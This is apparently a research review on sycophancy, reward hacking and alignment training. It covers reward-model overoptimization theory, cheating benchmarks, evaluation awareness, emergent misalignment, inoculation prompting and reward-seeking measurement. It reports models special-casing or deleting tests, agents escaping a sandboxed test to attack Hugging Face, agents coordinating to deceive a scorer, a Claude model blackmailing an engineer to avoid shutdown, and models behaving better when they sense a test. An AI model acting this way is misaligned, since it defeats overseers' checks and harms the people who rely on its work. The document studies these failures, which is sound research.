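Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Because a profile affects the model after training, a lab that corrected its training reward would still have to test the model with memory switched on.

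Bhattacharjee and colleagues also re-examined the human ratings, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one, so a positive margin means that raters favoured agreement.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
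|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right, which weakens the simple account that people teach models to flatter them. A model could still mistakenly learn from those cases to associate agreement itself with reward. Chatbot Arena voters also strongly preferred answers that validated people who were in the wrong. These voters judge answers to their own prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

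### Do users want to be flattered?

OpenAI released the April 2025 update because the people who tried it liked it. Similarly, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers in four preference datasets were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. In a separate 2026 study in *Science*, they found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less inclined to repair a quarrel.

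Users also objected in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many complained that they had lost a warmer and more familiar companion, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. Many users missed GPT-4o's tone or had built routines around it, so the protest doesn't prove that they wanted sycophancy. But a lab may struggle to separate a warm tone from sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

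This gives labs a commercial reason to tolerate some sycophancy, particularly if they judge success by ratings or by how often people return. It also makes sycophancy harder to catch than hallucination. A user who discovers that a model invented a court case will complain, but a user who gets praise for a bad business plan may give the response a thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues found that people usually preferred a well-explained correction to flattery. Raters in the Community Alignment data slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid. So a lab can reduce sycophancy without always displeasing its users, especially if its models explain their disagreement well.

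### Can preference comparisons be repaired?

Some researchers doubt that better ratings will ever solve the problem. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that asking people which answer is better reduces many considerations, such as accuracy, tone and the user's circumstances, to a single choice. Those choices still reflect agreement with the user because it is easy to notice and correlates with quality, and Cheng argues that more data would have the same flaw. Cheng proposes teaching models mainly from what people reject, because people can identify a factual error or a broken safety rule without settling what the ideal answer would be. As evidence that negative signals can be enough, Cheng cites a method that only penalizes wrong reasoning and matches standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks.

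Cheng is right that collecting more of the same ratings would not remove a consistent bias. Under Shapira and colleagues' assumptions, a reward model with unlimited data would reproduce its raters' bias exactly. They, too, see their result as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models.

But the evidence doesn't show that the bias is unavoidable. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The margins in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' table also vary widely, from +23.4 to −2.3 for the same kind of claim, so it matters which raters a lab chooses and what it asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training, so that training doesn't push a model to agree where it should correct the user. They haven't yet trained a model on rebalanced data.

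Cheng also claims that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it with a written list of principles, and cites Sharma and colleagues for the comparison. Their results don't support it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 held most firmly to its answers when a user suggested a wrong one. The low rates for newer Claude models in the Meta study fit Cheng's claim better, but that study didn't investigate what caused them.

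Written rules can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge that followed such instructions. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. But the researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced changes in both directions. The instructions described desirable qualities, so the experiment doesn't test the prohibitions that Cheng favours.

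Prohibitions work best when someone can establish that an answer is wrong. This is possible in mathematics, but many people ask chatbots about things like a quarrel with a sister or a plan to quit their job, and a grader may have no way to tell whether agreeing with them is a mistake. Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness and tone will still need preference data, so the practical choice is how to combine that data with prohibitions. OpenAI combined the two for GPT-5 by adding a sycophancy score to a training process that still had other rewards for helpfulness.

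## Did the theory of imperfect rewards change reinforcement learning?

Sycophancy is one result of a more general problem. The reward in reinforcement learning is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a model trained hard enough on a proxy may stop doing what they want. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 for monetary targets. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing the course.

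A learned reward is imperfect partly because it is noisy. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. When answers are chosen for their high scores, only half of the apparent improvement is real, because the scores reflect random error as much as quality. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that such noise can't make answers worse, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. They attribute actual declines in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

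### When is a proxy safe to maximize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a model $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

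If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

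Even the safe proxy ranks a worse plan above a better one if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns only 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when a model can choose its actions at random, as language models do with tokens, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all possible models exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Each reward's average is a weighted sum of how often a model takes each action in each situation, so outside those two cases, some small change in behaviour raises one average and lowers the other.

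No realistic reward meets this condition, so the theorem does not give labs a better reward to use. Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are best treated as aids to training rather than as goals to maximize. They acknowledged that their definition is conservative because it counts models that training might never reach. They also noted that a hackable proxy may be safe when optimization is limited.

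*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply, under which reward hacking occurs when a model optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a baseline model. A lab could check for this by having people compare a trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

### How much optimization is too much?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far training can go before it does harm. Collecting human ratings at every stage was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against the small reward models while tracking the gold score.

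They did this either with reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is set to zero, the curves fit

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects the early gains and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the best distance $d^*$ and the gold score there:

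$$d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{a/b-1},\quad R = b\,d^* \qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{best of }n} = \frac{a}{2b},\quad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

In reinforcement learning with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a distance of 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20). If training continues, the score falls to about 1.3 at a distance of 8, and the whole gain is gone at 12.2 (a KL divergence of about 148). By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the model is reward hacking only beyond that last point, although training has been lowering the gold score since the peak.

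For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

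A lab would still struggle to calculate its own stopping point, because estimating $a$ and $b$ for its reward model requires a reliable measure of true quality, which labs lack. The number of comparisons to buy is also uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. The experiment also left out cases in which people prefer the wrong answer, for example because it flatters them, since the gold model was correct by definition.

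Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train directly on preferences, the approach Meta chose for Llama 3. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

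### When does a KL penalty fail?

The KL penalty is the standard protection against an imperfect reward, and Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

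*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty offers no protection in some conditions. It treats the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and the result depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives certain strange answers a score of $t$, and the starting model produces one with a tiny probability $q$. A lab trains the model until it produces them with probability $1/t$. Its average reward rises by about 1, and the KL divergence is approximately

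$$\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{1}{t\,q} - 1\right)$$

With a heavy tail of $q = 1/t^2$, the KL divergence required to exploit the flaw falls from 0.036 when $t$ is 100 to 0.006 when $t$ is 1,000, so more extreme flaws take less divergence to exploit. With a light tail of $q = e^{-t}$, the figures are 0.94 and 0.99, so the penalty still discourages exploitation. Under heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

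Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. The catastrophe the theorem describes was therefore unlikely with these models. But the theory's reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and in real reward models the two are probably related, so that result doesn't strictly apply.

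The proposed remedy is a reward with light tails or an upper limit. By then, labs were already adopting rewards with an upper limit for mathematics and code, though for other reasons.

### Which safeguards came before the theory?

Labs were using the main safeguards before 2022. By 2020, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were adjusting the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. In early 2022, Anthropic's researchers described collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model, and Gao and colleagues cite them for the practice.

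The law did make it possible to estimate how much fresh comparisons help. If a lab divides the same total distance into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the peak score from 1.8 to about 3.0. This estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances from each round can be added together, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

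Meta collected preferences in weekly batches for Llama 2, its 2023 model, and gathered new ones using the latest version before each round of training. Meta explained in its technical report that a reward model becomes less accurate on unfamiliar answers, but credited a 2020 paper for the point. The practice matches the theory's advice, but it is not evidence that the theory influenced Meta.

Other safeguards spread later. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed averaging the parameters of several separately trained reward models as a defence against reward hacking. This is similar to using an ensemble, in which several reward models each score the answer, but it takes less compute. Google's Gemma 3 report, from March 2025, describes training with reward models averaged in this way.

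The KL penalty has become less common in training with automatically checked rewards. Ai2 used it for OLMo 2 but dropped it for Olmo 3. The lab reported that this did not lead to over-optimization and pointed to other labs that had also dropped the penalty. Gao and colleagues' finding would have supported that decision, but Ai2 justified it by its own results and other labs' practice.

### Why did labs move to automatic checks?

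In mathematics and programming, a lab can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Rewards from these checkers became central to training reasoning models in 2024 and 2025.

DeepSeek gave the clearest account of its reasons in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without a learned reward model because it had found that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek had also tried a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning, and it cited Gao and colleagues when explaining why it gave this up.

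The explanation predates the change by more than two years, and DeepSeek named it. But DeepSeek adopted only the diagnosis. The 2022 paper had suggested that larger reward models and more comparisons would reduce over-optimization, and DeepSeek instead abandoned learned rewards for these tasks.

Improving capability was at least as strong a motive for switching from reward models to automatic checks as avoiding over-optimization. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. An automatic check takes little compute and stays accurate however long the lab trains, so a lab interested only in benchmark scores would have had good reason to switch. The two motives are hard to separate because over-optimization helps explain why reward models couldn't have supported the same amount of training.

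DeepSeek still needed a learned reward for qualities such as helpfulness. In the version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. This is early stopping in practice, although DeepSeek appears to have found the limit by experiment rather than from a formula.

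### How did cheating return?

A reward that is either 0 or 1 can't take extreme values, so the failure that Kwa and colleagues described can't occur. But a model can still cheat, because a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same point as a correct one.

Suppose a lab asks a model to write a function that sorts lists, and one of the tests uses the list 3, 1, 2. The model can pass that test by special-casing it, which means writing a function that returns 1, 2, 3 whenever it is given that list. If the model can edit the test file, it can also delete the test or make it always pass. The tests resemble the cleaning robot's proxy because they reward success on a few inputs, while the user cares about all of them.

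In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported special-casing and attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The behaviour is now common enough that researchers publish papers on it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes agents that reason openly about fooling the grader. Some ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning.

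Models also cheat outside programming. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or finding the answer in a file's metadata. In 72% of the episodes with reward hacking, the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

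### Repairing environments and graders

Since the checking program is now the source of error, labs can reduce reward hacking by fixing it. They can hide the tests, make the test files read-only, remove answers from places the model can reach and discard tasks that have no honest solution. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent unintended solutions.

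Such repairs can work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before. However, they had already finished training, so the hardening only reduced their opportunities to cheat. The result doesn't show whether training in hardened environments would make models less inclined to cheat.

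In the same study, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. Thaman interprets this to mean that post-training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

Labs can also add a grader that looks for cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks where agents could easily special-case or edit the tests, and compared ways of catching this. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But using such a judge to set the reward brings back a learned score and the risk of over-optimizing it. A model might learn to cheat in ways the judge doesn't recognize.

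Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 special-cased tests 67% and 69% less often, on average, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said it had improved its detection of hacking during training and made its environments harder to exploit. Anthropic had reported the problem in a system card three months earlier, and no new theorem appeared between the two reports.

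OpenAI reported an even larger drop in September 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a version of ExploitGym to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. On a broader internal test of safety in computer use, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. As with Astra's lower hallucination rate, OpenAI hasn't said how much of these drops came from better grading.

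### What do current cheating rates show?

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

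| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be due to chance, although the order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates.

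Current methods can clearly achieve low rates, and a lab's rate can change quickly. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate for Opus fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. But Gray Swan tests finished models, which differ in size, data and almost every stage of training. Its figures don't show whether a lab repaired its environments or trained its models to respect boundaries, and they aren't evidence that a lab with a low rate used the theory.

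A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan scores them equally. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

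Anthropic's own tests support this. It used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the models behave better or worse.

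Methods for detecting cheating are also imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests with an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

Cheating also depends on what an agent sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record of teammates' work was empty. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

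## Did experiments on how reward hacking spreads change production training?

Labs would have more reason to worry about reward hacking if a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. Users can check an agent's code for special cases written only to pass the tests, but they have less protection against a model that has become generally deceptive.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad behaviour can spread beyond the task a model was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

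In a second version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but training on it did not cause the wider misbehaviour, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The usual explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining, then generalizes from what its behaviour implies about which kind it is. Someone who secretly plants a security flaw is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one for a class is being helpful.

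In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected this effect to reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on unfamiliar prompts. But they explain the effect differently, arguing that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task.

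If the first explanation is right, a lab could limit the damage by changing what cheating implies about the model. If the second is right, the lab has to stop the model from pursuing the grader's approval.

### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting follows from the first explanation. If a lab suspects that some of its programming tasks reward cheating but can't find them all, it can add a line to the training prompt permitting the model to special-case the tests. Special-casing a test then no longer implies bad character, because the prompt allows it. The lab removes the line before releasing the model.

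In October 2025, teams led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers each published a paper on the method titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of Tan's demonstrations, the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers's team fine-tuned models on programs that passed only the tests provided. Asking for such programs during training made the models less likely to write them afterwards, with little loss of programming ability.

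The Spanish example suggests that the method doesn't depend on the model's character, since speaking Spanish implies nothing about its morals. Tan and colleagues proposed that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. When a model is fine-tuned on a choice between two responses, an example pushes up the log-odds of the chosen response in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If a prompt raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training worked best, as this explanation predicts.

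In reinforcement learning, allowing cheating in the prompt also changes which motives earn reward. If the prompt forbids cheating but the grader rewards it, a model that ignores instructions outscores one that obeys them. If the prompt allows cheating, the obedient model can score just as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the general point that inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations compete during training.

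Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which models still generalized in undesirable ways. The model also still cheats during training, so it may cheat again if a user's prompt resembles the one that permitted cheating.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, proposed another way to contain what a model learns from cheating. When an automated monitor detects a hack, the method confines the resulting update to a designated set of parameters instead of penalizing the hack, and the lab deletes those parameters after training. In experiments, deleting them could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The team, which included a researcher from Anthropic, tested the method only on small models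 with simple monitors.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has described in detail how a related idea changed its production training. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several labs, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and tested remedies, mostly by further training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

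They considered whether Anthropic's alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether training for other abilities had generalized badly, and whether the safety training had gaps. They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation with emails to read and tools to use, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of which comes from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training had become tied to the Claude character.

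The team first tried training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this had little effect. They then used system prompts to elicit responses that discussed the ethics of the situation, and deleted those prompts before training. Training on these responses worked much better, although the AI made the right choice in both sets.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment in three scenarios |
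|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because its examples looked least like the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%.

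These results fit the idea that a model learns what kind of agent it is from its own behaviour. An AI that declines to blackmail someone might be principled or might not have noticed the opportunity, and stating its reasons removes the ambiguity. Deleting the system prompt is like inoculation in reverse. Inoculation leaves an instruction in the training data to account for bad behaviour, whereas Kutasov and colleagues removed the instruction that would have accounted for good behaviour. They also report that placing a ruthless instruction before highly aligned responses during training reduced misalignment further, which fits the same idea because behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

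The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues write that their findings are the basis of most updates to safety and alignment training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differed in other ways, and Anthropic improved its training environments and rewards over the same period, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

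Anthropic therefore completed all four steps of adoption, but for a failure other than reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They also rejected the idea that the blackmail came from other training generalizing badly, partly because alignment improved during reinforcement learning. That improvement is weak evidence on this point because the reinforcement learning in their persistence experiment used only environments designed to make the model harmless. The experiment couldn't show what happens when a model trains on programming tasks that reward cheating.

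*Training for Alignment*, by the MIT economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026), gives a formal model of how training changes an agent's character. A principal, such as a firm or an AI lab, can prescribe the agent's actions only in some situations. The agent adjusts its preferences in response and acts on them in all other situations. In the model, the best training usually demands stricter behaviour in the trained situations than the principal wants there, so that the agent's preferences shift far enough for the untrained ones.

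In their model, it also helps to choose training situations for how well they generalize, as Anthropic did with its advice examples. But if a principal can train only a small share of situations, choosing them for their direct benefit is nearly as good. A lab is usually in that position, so Anthropic's results suggest that some situations generalize much better than they can in the model. If the principal is pessimistic about how the agent might generalize, the best policy in the model can be to undercorrect or even not to train at all.

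### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

A model can behave well in training without having a good character, because it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model whose goal is to help the user act identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. In one transcript they selected, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one.

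To separate the two motives, the team changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader now disfavours, the measure of reward-seeking is

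$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The reversal is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a style may generalize that preference to users. In early experiments without the reversal, the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. After they added it, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had been deliberately trained to please, whether the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

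They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 programming evaluations. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

The effect extended to honesty. The models worked on a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

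| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A lab that tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that the training had worked.

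Reward hacking made this tendency stronger. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in a copy trained to reward hack. This supports the second explanation of how cheating spreads, because the copy became more responsive to the grader in general. Learned malice alone would not explain why the copy's code moved closer to what the grader preferred.

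The results come from one production run and a limited set of tasks, and OpenAI normally adds safety training that these versions of o3 lacked. The documents may also have influenced the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break promises less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Ai2's Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training recipe, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

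Labs already look for this failure. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned in training, so some of that reward had depended on thinking about the grader.

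### How a trait spreads during training

Reward can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact equation for this, which turned out to be the one that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, such as reward-seeking, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level $T$ is

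$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive if training favours answers that show the trait. The second term measures changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

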